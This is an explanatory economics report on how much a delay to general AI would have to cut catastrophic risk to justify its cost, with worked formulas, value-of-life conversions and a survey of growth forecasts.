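# Break-even risk reductions for delaying general AI

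## What is a break-even risk reduction?

A break-even risk reduction is the amount by which a precaution must lower the chance of a disaster for its benefits to equal its costs. Here the precaution is delaying general AI, and the disaster is a catastrophe that such AI might cause, at worst the death of everyone.

General AI means artificial intelligence that can do most of the tasks people do, including research, at or above human level. Narrow AI means AI built for a limited set of tasks, however well it does them, such as a program that predicts protein structures better than any chemist.

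The largest gains and the largest dangers from AI probably come from the same systems. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones, starts with the large improvements already made in protein folding and speech recognition, then considers AI that might begin to innovate by itself. Jones argues that once machines produce ideas, the number and quality of human researchers may no longer limit growth. He adds that the world in which AI raises living standards most is also the one in which it seems most likely to threaten human existence.

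Published definitions of general AI vary. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, considers AI that is significantly better than humans at most tasks. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite a survey of machine-learning researchers that used a stricter standard, requiring a machine to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A forecast for one definition does not apply to the other. It is also unclear how capable a system must be to count as general. A chatbot that drafts emails and helps with code already does many unrelated tasks, so anyone estimating the cost of a delay has to decide whether people keep using it in the meantime.

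### The choice and the formula

Suppose the world could either launch general AI now, taking the gains and the risk together, or use only narrow AI for D years and launch general AI afterwards, when researchers may have learned how to make it safer. Jones mentions the second option at the end of his paper, saying it may be best to wait until the risk falls.

Delaying general AI means people go without whatever it would have added beyond what narrow tools supply. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. A patient who waits for a safer operation may get worse in the meantime. The simplest version of the break-even calculation counts only lost income and leaves out deaths that faster medical progress might have prevented.

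Call the chance of catastrophe p₀ if general AI launches now and p₁ if it launches after the delay. Call the value at stake V, meaning what the catastrophe would destroy per person, and the cost of the delay C, also per person. Launching now carries an expected loss of p₀ × V. Waiting carries an expected loss of p₁ × V, plus C. The two come out equal when (p₀ − p₁) × V = C, and dividing both sides by V gives the formula:

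break-even risk reduction = cost of delay / value at stake

The break-even reduction is the same whatever the initial risk, because only the size of the fall matters. C and V must be in the same unit, and the most convenient is a year of consumption, the amount an average person consumes in a year at today's level. The cost C can be a single loss or one that grows for decades. This changes its size enormously, but the break-even reduction is still C divided by V.

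### Putting a life into years of consumption

The denominator needs a value for human life, and economists use the misleadingly named value of a statistical life. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the standard illustration. If 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to cut their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000, the group would pay $10 million in total, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million. It measures what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, and EPA stresses that it does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

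Economists estimate such numbers by surveying people or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay workers accept for a more dangerous job. Regulators use the results to judge rules. Platypus Economics, a newsletter that explains Jones's work to general readers, gives the example of airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save roughly 5,000 lives. That is $1.2 million per life, a bargain if a life is worth $10 million.

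Jones converts the $10 million into years of consumption. The figure is for a 40-year-old who might live 40 more years, so each remaining year is worth about $250,000. Average consumption per person in the United States is about $40,000 a year. Dividing $250,000 by $40,000 gives 6.25, which Jones rounds to 6. This ratio is the value of a life-year, v, and it means that people behave as though a year of being alive were worth about six times what they consume in it. The ratio exceeds one because the consumption that keeps people fed and housed is worth far more to them than the last part of what they consume.

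Forty remaining years of life, each valued at 6 years of consumption, give V a base value of 240 years of consumption. Without rounding, it would be 250. V is measured per person for people now alive, and it leaves out future generations and catastrophes that kill only some people.

Other published inputs change the ratio, though not by much. In the 2025 paper, Jones keeps the $10 million but divides it by consumption of $56,000 per person, the US figure for 2023, and gets about 180. This ratio is lower partly because it updates consumption but not the value of a life. The US Department of Transportation raises its value of a life as prices and incomes rise. The current version of its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $13.2 million for 2023 and $14.2 million for 2025. Dividing the 2023 value by Jones's 2023 consumption figure gives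 about 236 (author's arithmetic: 13.2 million / 56,000), close to the base case. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the World Health Organization, gives 156 for the United States, but it divides by income per person, which is larger than consumption.

Jones is now on leave from Stanford and works at Anthropic, an AI developer. Both papers predate the move, according to Platypus Economics.

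### A small example

If a delay costs each person 2 percent of one year's consumption, once, the break-even risk reduction is 0.02 / 240, or about 1 in 12,000 (author's arithmetic, as are the other figures under this heading). The answer is the same in dollars, since 2 percent of $40,000 is $800, which is one part in 12,000 of the $9.6 million at stake (240 × $40,000). With Jones's later ratio of 180, the threshold rises to 1 in 9,000.

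The formula also gives the most a delay can cost and still break even for a given reduction in risk. Lowering the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 240 = 2.4 years of consumption, so a delay that achieves this breaks even if it costs each person that much. Jones makes the same calculation in dollars. One percent of $10 million is $100,000, which is more than a year of US output per person (about $85,000).

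Break-even risk reductions are measured in percentage points, which are easy to confuse with proportional cuts. If the chance of catastrophe falls from 10 percent to 9 percent, it falls by one point, which is a tenth of the risk. A fall from 50 percent to 49 percent is also one point, but only a fiftieth of the risk. The formula gives its answer in points because a one-point reduction saves the same expected number of lives whatever the initial risk. The effects of safety measures are often stated as proportions, such as "halves the risk", and comparing such a claim with the threshold requires knowing the initial risk.

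The table converts two thresholds into the share of the initial risk that a delay would have to remove. The first is the threshold for the delay above, and the second is 1/240, or about 0.42 percentage points, for a delay that costs a full year of consumption.

| Initial risk | Share to remove if the delay costs 2% of a year's consumption | Share to remove if it costs a full year's consumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
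| 10% | 0.08% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | impossible |
| 0.01% | 83% | impossible |

"Impossible" means that the threshold is larger than the initial risk. If that risk is only 1 in 1,000, a delay that sacrifices a year of consumption is not worthwhile, even if it removes all of the risk. The formula leaves out the initial risk, but that risk still limits how much any delay can reduce it.

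### A threshold to compare with an estimate

The break-even figure does not depend on how much a delay would reduce risk. For example, airbags cost $6 billion a year, so at $10 million a life they break even at 600 lives saved a year (author's arithmetic). This calculation uses only the cost of airbags and the value of a life, so the answer would be 600 even if airbags saved nobody. The figure of 5,000 lives saved comes from a separate estimate, and airbags are worth their cost because that estimate is higher than 600.

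For general AI, the hard part is separately estimating how much safer a launch would be after D years, and why. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) is one recent attempt. In its benchmark case, a one-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, when AI capability is climbing fast, removes 0.117 of cumulative hazard, the danger added up over time. A pause that moves computing power from AI development into safety research produces knowledge about twice as fast and removes 0.255. Later months are worth less, and from about month 16 the benchmark pause does net harm, because the existing model is already dangerous and new knowledge has little hazard left to prevent.

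Those numbers depend on assumptions about how fast safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. They are also in units of hazard, so they would need converting into percentage points before being compared with a break-even figure. Still, they estimate how much a delay would reduce risk, which is what the break-even figure should be compared with, and they can be zero or negative. If nobody learns anything useful during a delay, the risk stays the same, and the delay falls short of the break-even threshold, however low it is.

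An estimate of the risk reduction can be imprecise as long as it falls on the correct side of the break-even threshold. Shulman and Thornley rely on this when they argue for more government spending against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They write that their risk figures need not be exact, since "it often suffices that the risks exceed some low value." If the break-even figure is 1 in 12,000, an expert who thinks a delay would cut the risk by half a percentage point and one who thinks it would cut it by five points should still agree that the delay passes. If the figure is two points, the answer depends on whose estimate is right.

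### How far the value of life stretches

The figure of 240 comes from ordinary people's choices about small risks, mostly in rich countries. Applying it to human extinction is an assumption, partly because the changes in risk may be larger. EPA says its rules typically reduce a person's risk of death by up to 1 in 1,000 a year, and Pega and colleagues give 1 in 10,000 as a typical change. The small example above, at 1 in 12,000, is within that range. A delay that costs more than about a quarter of a year's consumption has a threshold above 1 in 1,000 (author's arithmetic: 0.001 × 240 = 0.24), which is outside the range.

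The exchange rate cannot hold far beyond that range. At 240, a person would give up all 40 remaining years of consumption to remove a risk of one in six (author's arithmetic: 40 / 240), but nobody could survive without consuming anything. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic*, a study of Covid-19 policy, has the same problem at risks near 1 in 100 a year. It adjusts the value of a statistical life for large changes, since each further cut in risk is worth less to people than the one before. The same adjustment here would lower V and raise the threshold.

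Extinction also differs in kind from the death of part of the population, which raises V. Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person faces the same odds either way. He concedes that many people see the two as different, and that their view could justify more caution about AI. Colmer made a milder version of this argument during the pandemic, saying that the usual methods probably understated the benefits of reducing Covid deaths by an unknown amount, and questioning how helpful they were in such a crisis.

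The number also depends on whose choices it is based on. OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, the largest review of this research, pools 277 studies from 49 countries, but most of the studies come from Europe and North America. Its average values for a life range from about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries to $8.5 million in the United States. Expressing these values in years of consumption hides most of that gap, because both this review and the WHO study assume that the value of a life rises in proportion to income. The evidence for that assumption is thinnest in poor countries, where OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* advises analysts to also test a steeper relation, in which a 1 percent difference in income goes with a 1.5 percent difference in the value of a life. Applying that relation to a country with a tenth of the United States'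 income lowers the value of a life from 240 years of consumption to about 76, and raises the break-even risk reduction in the small example from 1 in 12,000 to about 1 in 3,800 (author's arithmetic: 240 × √0.1, then 0.02 / 76).

Regulators have trouble valuing even small, familiar risks. In January 2026, the EPA stopped putting a money value on the lives saved by its rules on fine particles and ozone, saying its past valuations were too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The Department of Transportation still publishes its figure. A V of 240 built from such values is a rough estimate that could be off by a factor of two or three. Every break-even figure would then be off by the same factor in the opposite direction, so doubling V would halve each one.

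## How much income does a delay cost?

The cost of a delay depends mostly on whether general AI would raise income once or make it grow faster permanently. A one-time gain is lost only during the delay, but if AI speeds up growth, an economy that starts late can stay behind for decades. In both cases, the cost also depends on the share forgone (s), the fraction of AI's economic gain that narrow tools would not deliver during the delay. The examples below set s to one half as a placeholder, and the evidence on s is discussed later.

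### A one-off gain

Suppose general AI raises output by a level gain G, after which growth returns to its old rate. During a delay of D years, narrow tools supply (1 − s) × G of that gain and people go without the remaining s × G each year. Once general AI launches they have all of it. The cost is

C = s × G × D

A ten-year delay that forgoes half of a 1 percent level gain costs 0.5 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.05 years of consumption, or about $2,000 for someone who consumes $40,000 a year. Dividing by 240 gives a break-even risk reduction of about 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 4,800. The figures under this heading and the next are this report's own calculations.

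The formula still works if the gain builds up gradually. A ten-year delay moves the whole build-up ten years later, so people still go without each part of the gain for ten years, and the total loss is the same.

### Faster growth

Suppose AI adds e to annual growth for as long as its effect lasts. During the delay, narrow tools supply (1 − s) × e of this, so the delayed economy falls behind by another s × e each year. When the delay ends after D years, the gap is s × e × D. Both economies then grow at the same rate, so the gap stays constant.

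To get the cost over a horizon of H years, add up the gap in each year. It grows steadily during the delay, so it averages half its final size for D years, and it is at full size for the remaining H − D years. The sum is

C = s × e × D × (H − D/2)

With eight points of extra growth, s = 1/2, D = 10 and H = 40 (the remaining years of life of the person used for the base value of 240), the final gap is 0.5 × 0.08 × 10 = 0.4, or 40 percent of a year's income. Multiplying by 35 gives a loss of 14 years of consumption, which is 280 times the loss in the level example. The break-even risk reduction is 14 / 240, or about 5.8 points. The delayed economy is about five years behind throughout, because ten years at half speed produce only five years' worth of the extra growth.

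Some forecasts combine the two kinds of gain. *Forecasts of AI Growth Extended* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises a scenario by the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek in which AI makes office and other cognitive workers 30 percent more productive. Cognitive work is about 60 percent of the economy, so output rises by 18 percent over ten years, and growth is also one percentage point a year faster from then on. Under the same delay, postponing the 18 percent gain loses 0.9 years of consumption and postponing the faster growth loses 1.75. The delay therefore breaks even if it reduces risk by about 1.1 percentage points.

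The growth formula measures each year's gap as a fraction of that year's income. The gap is much larger in today's dollars, because forty years of eight percent growth make people about 25 times richer. Measured that way, the shortfall adds up to about 95 years of today's consumption. But a dollar matters less to someone 25 times richer. Adding fractions instead of dollars assumes that losing 10 percent of income hurts equally at any income. If extra income loses value faster than that, the cost is below 14.

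The formula also gives a loss in year 40 the same weight as a loss next year. Discounting at 2 percent a year cuts the cost from 14 to about 9.1 years of consumption. The $10 million value of a life is what people would pay today, so there is a good case for leaving V at 240, in which case the threshold falls to 3.8 points. If one instead keeps the value of each life-year at 6 and discounts those years as well, V falls to 165 and the threshold drops only to 5.5 points.

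### Why 5.8 points is too high

The 5.8-point figure assumes fast growth in its numerator but none in its denominator. The 14 years of lost consumption arise only if incomes grow quickly for four decades, yet the 240 is based on today's income throughout. Jones gives a formula for how the value of a life-year rises as people get richer. If losing 10 percent of income hurts equally at any income, that value, measured in years of consumption, rises by one for every 2.7-fold rise in consumption. Eight extra points of annual growth would raise it from 6 today to 9.2 in year 40. The average is 7.6, so a catastrophe at launch would destroy life worth 304 years of consumption, and 14 / 304 is about 4.6 points. The figures under this heading are this report's own arithmetic and leave out ordinary growth, which would raise the value at stake a little more.

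That correction still leaves out when people face the risk. Let W₀ be the value of the years ahead if general AI launches now and no catastrophe follows. Let A be the value of the delay years, and W₁ the value of the years after a delayed launch, again without a catastrophe. The two choices are equally good when

(1 − p₀) × W₀ = A + (1 − p₁) × W₁

A is not multiplied by any chance of survival, because people live through the delay before they face the risk. Writing C for the lost income, W₀ − A − W₁, and rearranging gives

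break-even risk reduction = ((1 − p₀) × C − p₀ × A) / W₁

The term p₀ × A is a credit for facing the risk later. Suppose the initial risk is 10 percent and a one-year delay changes neither the risk nor income. Launching now puts all 40 remaining years at risk, an expected loss of 0.1 × 240 = 24 years of consumption. Launching next year puts 39 years at risk, an expected loss of 23.4. The difference of 0.6 years of consumption is worth as much as cutting the risk by about 0.25 percentage points. A one-year delay that costs less than 0.6 years of consumption is therefore worthwhile even if nobody learns anything about safety in the meantime. In Bostrom's comparison, a patient facing a dangerous operation gains in the same way from postponing it, because the patient is alive during the months before it.

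For the ten-year delay with eight points of extra growth, A is 62, W₁ is 228 and C is still 14. The lost income also counts for slightly less than before, because people lose it only if they would have survived an immediate launch. The table gives the exact thresholds for both examples, in percentage points.

| Initial risk | Eight points of extra growth | Level gain of 1 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
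| 1% | 5.8 (impossible) | −0.3 |
| 5% | 4.5 | −1.6 |
| 10% | 2.8 | −3.3 |
| 20% | −0.5 | −6.6 |

A negative number means that the delay breaks even when the risk rises by that much. The break-even risk reduction depends on the initial risk, and it turns negative once that risk passes about 18 percent in the growth example and about 0.08 percent in the level example.

The credit depends on two assumptions. The first is that the delay years are safe, which they would not be if someone built general AI in secret. The second is that only people now alive count. If the catastrophe would also destroy the lives of their descendants, W₁ is much larger and a few safe years matter less. With ten times as much at stake, the credit for a one-year delay at 10 percent risk shrinks to about 0.025 points.

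*The AI Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds a pause to Jones's model in a similar way. Growth is 2 percent a year during a six-month pause, then 30 percent once the AI is running. The AI also carries a yearly risk of extinction, which is 1 percent without the pause and 0.95 or 0.9 percent with it. The pause changes the total value of the future by between about −0.4 and +3.3 percent. It is beneficial only if the value of extra income falls slowly as people get richer, and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. According to the post, the losses come from discounting, because the pause postpones the gains from growth.

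### What narrow AI would still deliver

The cost in both formulas is proportional to s, the share forgone, so halving s halves the cost. Nobody has measured s. The closest study, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, compares two simulated economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps human researchers, who produce 1.1 to 1.9 times as many ideas with it as without it. In "Agent World", AI systems work and do research on their own, and eventually copy themselves. Each is as productive as one to ten people in ordinary work. Across 1,000 runs with different assumptions, growth averaged 1.8 percent a year without AI, 2.0 percent in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World.

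These averages imply that tools deliver 0.2 of a possible 4.0 points of extra annual growth, so the share forgone is 0.95. Using the median Agent World growth rate of 4.6 percent gives 0.93 (author's arithmetic, as are the other figures under this heading). The share of one half used in the examples therefore looks too generous to narrow AI, but the examples also assume eight points of possible extra growth, twice the average here, and the two errors nearly cancel. Half of eight points means the delayed economy grows four points a year more slowly, close to Sytsma's average gap of 3.8 points between the two worlds. The growth formula gives a cost of 13.3 years of consumption for that average gap and 9.1 years for the median gap of 2.6 points.

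The share forgone is as high as 0.95 partly because of how Sytsma defined the two worlds. In Tool World, AI raises output only by speeding up research, so the model leaves out the extra work that a programmer or call-centre worker gets done with an AI assistant. Tool World's output ends up only 3 percent above the economy without AI. If tools instead raised output by 18 percent by 2045, as in Baily and colleagues' scenario, the share forgone would fall to about 0.7 on the median figures. Agent World is a best case, in which AI is safe and job losses cause no disruption. A less successful Agent World would lower the share further. Sytsma describes both worlds as extremes and expects reality to fall between them.

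The argument for a smaller share is that people could still do a lot with the AI they already have. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in 2026, proposes a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. A Semafor column on the plan says that existing systems could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today, as long as companies build more data centres. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said in a podcast interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that AI frozen at its current level would still, over 20 years, change the economy about as much as the internet did.

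This supports a low share forgone only if the gain from going further is modest, and in *AI 2040* it is very large. The plan halts progress in the mid-2030s at AI that matches top human experts at almost everything, which is general AI by the definition used here. Growth in the scenario exceeds 80 percent a year from 2033, and according to a footnote, the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, which is between seven and eight doublings. Even if existing systems doubled incomes in that decade, a much larger gain than the internet produced, the share forgone would be about 0.87. So if the project's growth forecasts are right, a freeze would give up most of the gain.

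Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) gives a more direct estimate, though it is a guess based on inputs the blogger calls "fairly arbitrary". It models a pause in training new frontier systems. If 25, 50 or 80 percent of AI's near-term economic value depends on such training, the US stock market immediately falls by 22, 28 or 31 percent respectively. The blogger also expects robotics to keep improving almost as fast during a pause, because existing AI already has nearly enough general ability to make robots transformative. If that is right, factories and warehouses could get much of AI's benefit without smarter models, and the share forgone would be well below Sytsma's.

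On the opposing view, most of the gain comes only when AI can do nearly all human work. *AI Risks Are Not Fundamentally Unique* argues that AI able to replace human labour would raise growth at least tenfold and account for nearly all of it, so stopping AI would be like stopping technology itself. It compares a pause today to a pause on electricity in 1880. Sytsma's simulations fit this view. Economies where AI agents make up less than a quarter of researchers gain little, while those where they make up more than 90 percent grow at least 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World by 2045.

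Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* finds larger gains from partial automation. Its model also predicts explosive growth only near full automation, but it gives 12 percent growth a year once AI has taken over 40 percent of tasks, even with several constraints on growth included. That is about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. If full automation meant 30 percent growth and the world economy otherwise grew at 3 percent, stopping at 40 percent of tasks would forgo about two thirds of the extra growth. To get that far during a delay, thousands of separate narrow tools would have to cover 40 percent of what people do at work. Much of that work consists of switching between small, varied tasks, which narrow tools do worst.

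The share forgone probably also rises with the size of the gain. If AI's whole effect is a 1 percent level gain, that gain probably comes from faster drafting, coding and customer service, which existing tools already provide, so s could be well under a half. Growth of several extra points a year requires AI that replaces workers and researchers, and in that case s is probably between 0.7 and 0.95. A calculation that combines a large growth forecast with a small s needs an explanation of how narrow tools produce so much growth.

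### Would the economy catch up?

The growth formula assumes that the delayed economy never regains lost ground, and this assumption matters more than the share forgone. The table keeps s = 1/2, eight points of extra growth, D = 10 and H = 40, and changes only what happens after general AI launches. Its figures, like the others under this heading, are the author's arithmetic, using the simple formula with V at 240.

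| After the delay, the economy | Cost in years of consumption | Break-even risk reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| catches up at once | 2 | 0.8 points |
| catches up over 10 years | 4 | 1.7 points |
| catches up over 30 years | 8 | 3.3 points |
| stays equally far behind | 14 | 5.8 points |
| keeps getting only half the extra growth | 32 | 13.3 points |

Poorer countries have often caught up by adopting technology that richer ones had already developed. If the whole world delays, there is no leader to copy, so a global catch-up would have to come from things that accumulate during the delay, such as chips, data centres and unused research ideas. Kokotajlo expects computing power to keep growing during a pause, so developers who restart afterwards could have 10 or even 100 times as much as before. AI would then improve faster than it would have without the pause, and income might also grow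 faster.

In *Financial Costs of an AI Pause*, Bayesian Investor assumes a two-year pause from 2028, followed by regulation that holds AI to half its unregulated rate of improvement. Forecast AI revenue in 2040 is then $26 trillion a year, compared with $200 trillion without a pause. The paused industry is about two years behind the unpaused one in 2030 and about five and a half years behind by 2040. The regulation after the pause causes most of this loss. The length of the pause hardly matters in the model, which has the stock market falling by 27.5 percent for a one-year pause and 29.6 percent for a four-year one. Any estimate of a delay's cost should therefore state what rules would follow it.

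Sytsma estimated that in Agent World, if AI agents could start copying themselves a year earlier, the gain would be worth a median of 0.6 of a year's GDP, counting output up to 2045 and discounting at 8 percent. The middle 90 percent of simulations range from 0.2 to 3.8. Treating a year's GDP as a year of consumption, the median gives a break-even risk reduction of 0.25 points for a one-year delay, with a range of 0.08 to 1.6. The median is about equal to the credit for facing a 10 percent risk one year later. It is somewhat inflated, because Sytsma's method moves the whole economy forward by a year, and ordinary growth of 1.8 percent would by itself produce a gain of about 0.2 of a year's GDP.

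Ending the count in 2045, by contrast, understates the cost, because an economy that stays behind keeps losing income after that. Sytsma estimated that safety benefits would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how much people dislike risk, to justify staying in Tool World until 2045. Letting the growth gap continue after 2045 raised the estimate to between 2.4 and 7.7 times.

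A fast rebound could also affect the risk from AI after a delay. Kokotajlo treats the extra computing power as a danger because, if the deal collapsed and countries raced again, AI would improve faster and leave less time to notice problems. Under his plan, the countries would destroy data centres built since the deal if that happened. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review by the blogger who wrote *Financial Costs of an AI Pause*, disputes the danger. It argues that the risk depends more on how much researchers know about controlling AI when the fast progress starts, and that they would know more after a pause. If Kokotajlo is right, the rebound that reduces the income lost to a delay also raises p₁, the risk after it, so a calculation that counts on catching up has to include both effects.

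## How far apart are forecasts of AI's effect on growth?

Published forecasts range from a total gain of about 1 percent over a decade to growth of about 30 percent a year. They differ partly because the low estimates mostly concern AI tools that businesses already use or could soon adopt, while the high ones concern AI that does nearly everything people do. Economists also disagree about how much general AI itself would add to growth. Depending on the answer, the break-even formula needs either a gain in the level of output or a higher growth rate.

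### Estimates for the next ten years

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, made one of the lowest estimates. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) multiplies the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. This method relies on Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics that small improvements raise economy-wide productivity by the cost saving on each activity, weighted by that activity's size. According to MIT's Sloan business school, Acemoglu expects companies to find AI profitable for only about 5 percent of tasks within ten years.

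Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP), meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined, by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. If AI affects 5 percent of tasks, this implies an average cost saving of about 13 percent on those tasks (author's arithmetic: 0.66 / 5). GDP rises by more, because more productive businesses also invest more. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate of the GDP gain as 1.1 to 1.6 percent. His method counts a single saving on a fixed set of tasks, so it yields a one-time rise in the level of output, not a lasting rise in its growth rate.

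The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework and counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. The estimated gain in GDP is 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075, according to a summary of earlier estimates in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The long-run gain is less than 0.04 percentage points a year.

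Small changes in the inputs greatly affect the forecast. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices in 2024 and estimated that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth, depending on how many tasks are profitable to automate and how fast companies adopt the tools. Their estimate is about 7 to 19 times Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year. They expected the boost to fade unless AI also automates research.

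OECD economists published similar figures. In 2024 they estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth, using a model of the whole economy in which industries that use little AI hold back total growth. Their 2025 estimate, also in the survey by Karger and colleagues, is that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker over ten years in the countries most exposed to AI.

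Goldman Sachs was more optimistic in 2023, forecasting a 7 percent rise in world GDP, worth about $7 trillion, and an extra 1.5 points a year of US productivity growth over ten years. Acemoglu cites both numbers as examples of large forecasts in a passage included in *Daron Acemoglu expects only a tiny macroeconomic impact of AI* (Sex, Drugs and Economics, 2025). The numbers differ partly because the second covers only the US. An extra 1.5 points a year for ten years would raise US output by about 16 percent (author's arithmetic: 1.015¹⁰ − 1), more than twice the forecast gain for the world.

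Karger and colleagues compare their results with nine standard forecasts of US growth, including the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) World Economic Outlook. Eight of the nine, including the IMF's, lie between 1.9 and 2.1 percent a year for 2025 to 2029. These forecasts cover the whole economy, so they provide a baseline for the break-even calculation but don't show how much growth comes from AI.

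None of these estimates fits a delay of general AI very well, because they measure what tools like today's would add. Combining them with a share forgone as high as 0.95 would be a mistake.

### Economists' forecasts for general AI

Karger and colleagues avoided this mismatch by asking everyone to forecast growth under the same AI scenarios. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 401 members of the public. They described three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, which is close to general AI, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave that scenario a 14 percent chance on average.

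The table shows median forecasts of yearly US GDP growth for 2045 to 2049. The last column gives the range from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th percentile that people gave.

| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid | Range if AI progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |
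| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |

The median economist expects general AI by 2030 to add only about one percentage point to growth two decades later. This is probably a slight underestimate, because the overall forecast used for comparison already includes some chance of rapid progress. Compared with the long-run growth of about 1.7 percent that government and private forecasters expect, the effect is 1.8 percentage points.

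The economists' most common reason was slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. Others pointed to ageing populations, trade wars, and the time needed to build power plants and data centres. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own research, reports that some doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has.

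In their survey, Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about the long run mainly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Better forecasts of AI progress would therefore settle only part of the argument about the cost of a delay. Cunningham, who wrote *Forecasts of AI Growth Extended*, has argued instead that forecasters mostly disagree about how capable AI will become.

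The sample is small and may not be representative. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them, about 3 percent (author's arithmetic), finished the survey. The economists who replied were younger and more often European than those invited, but reweighting the responses barely changed the results. A few experts forecast growth well above 10 percent, which a median doesn't show.

### How weak links hold back output

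A common explanation for the modest forecasts is that production is a chain of tasks, and the slowest ones limit total output. Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives the example of computers. People have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than they did in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, because even though a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

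The most detailed version is *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). Its model depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The paper sets σ to 0.3. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, so even an unlimited supply of some tasks leaves output limited by the rest.

Suppose machines become infinitely productive at a set of tasks that accounts for a share c of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

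(1 / (1 − c))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and infinitely cheap software raises GDP by 1/0.98 − 1, or about 2 percent. If σ is 0.3, the gain is below 1 percent. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI performing all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. GDP then rises by 18 percent at their value of σ, by 50 percent if σ is 0.5, and by 238 percent if it is 0.75. In a newer article by Jones, which Conversable Economist (2026) summarises, AI replaces cognitive labour that makes up half of all inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. That gain is nearly the same even though the automated share is a half rather than a third, which implies a lower σ of about 0.2 (author's arithmetic: 2^0.25 = 1.19).

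These gains are lower bounds because the formula leaves the freed workers and equipment idle. If the third of the economy's resources that had been doing cognitive work moved to the remaining tasks and was equally productive there, output of those tasks would rise by half. The total gain would then be nearly 80 percent instead of 18 (author's arithmetic: 1.5 × 1.19). The gain from free software would be about 3 percent instead of 1 if σ is 0.3, or 4 percent instead of 2 if σ is 0.5. Programmers need time to become good electricians, so the true gain lies between the lower and higher figures and rises as people retrain.

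Jones and Tonetti also simulate automation spreading over time, with faster research leading to more automation. In their slow scenario, machines improve about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, the average gap in US business since 1950. In their fast scenario, the gap is 9.5 points everywhere, as it has been in the computer industry.

In the slow simulation, average income in 2060 is only 13 percent above the old trend. In the fast one, growth rises from 4.2 percent in 2020 to nearly 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means that growth has gone beyond what the model can describe.

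The paper is labelled preliminary, and its results have changed. In February 2026, Markus' Academy's *Chad Jones & Chris Tonetti on Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarised an earlier version as giving explosive growth after a 75-year delay. By May, Jones's slides for a Stanford talk showed growth of 13 percent by 2040 in the fast simulation and an income gain of 15 percent in 2060 in the slow one.

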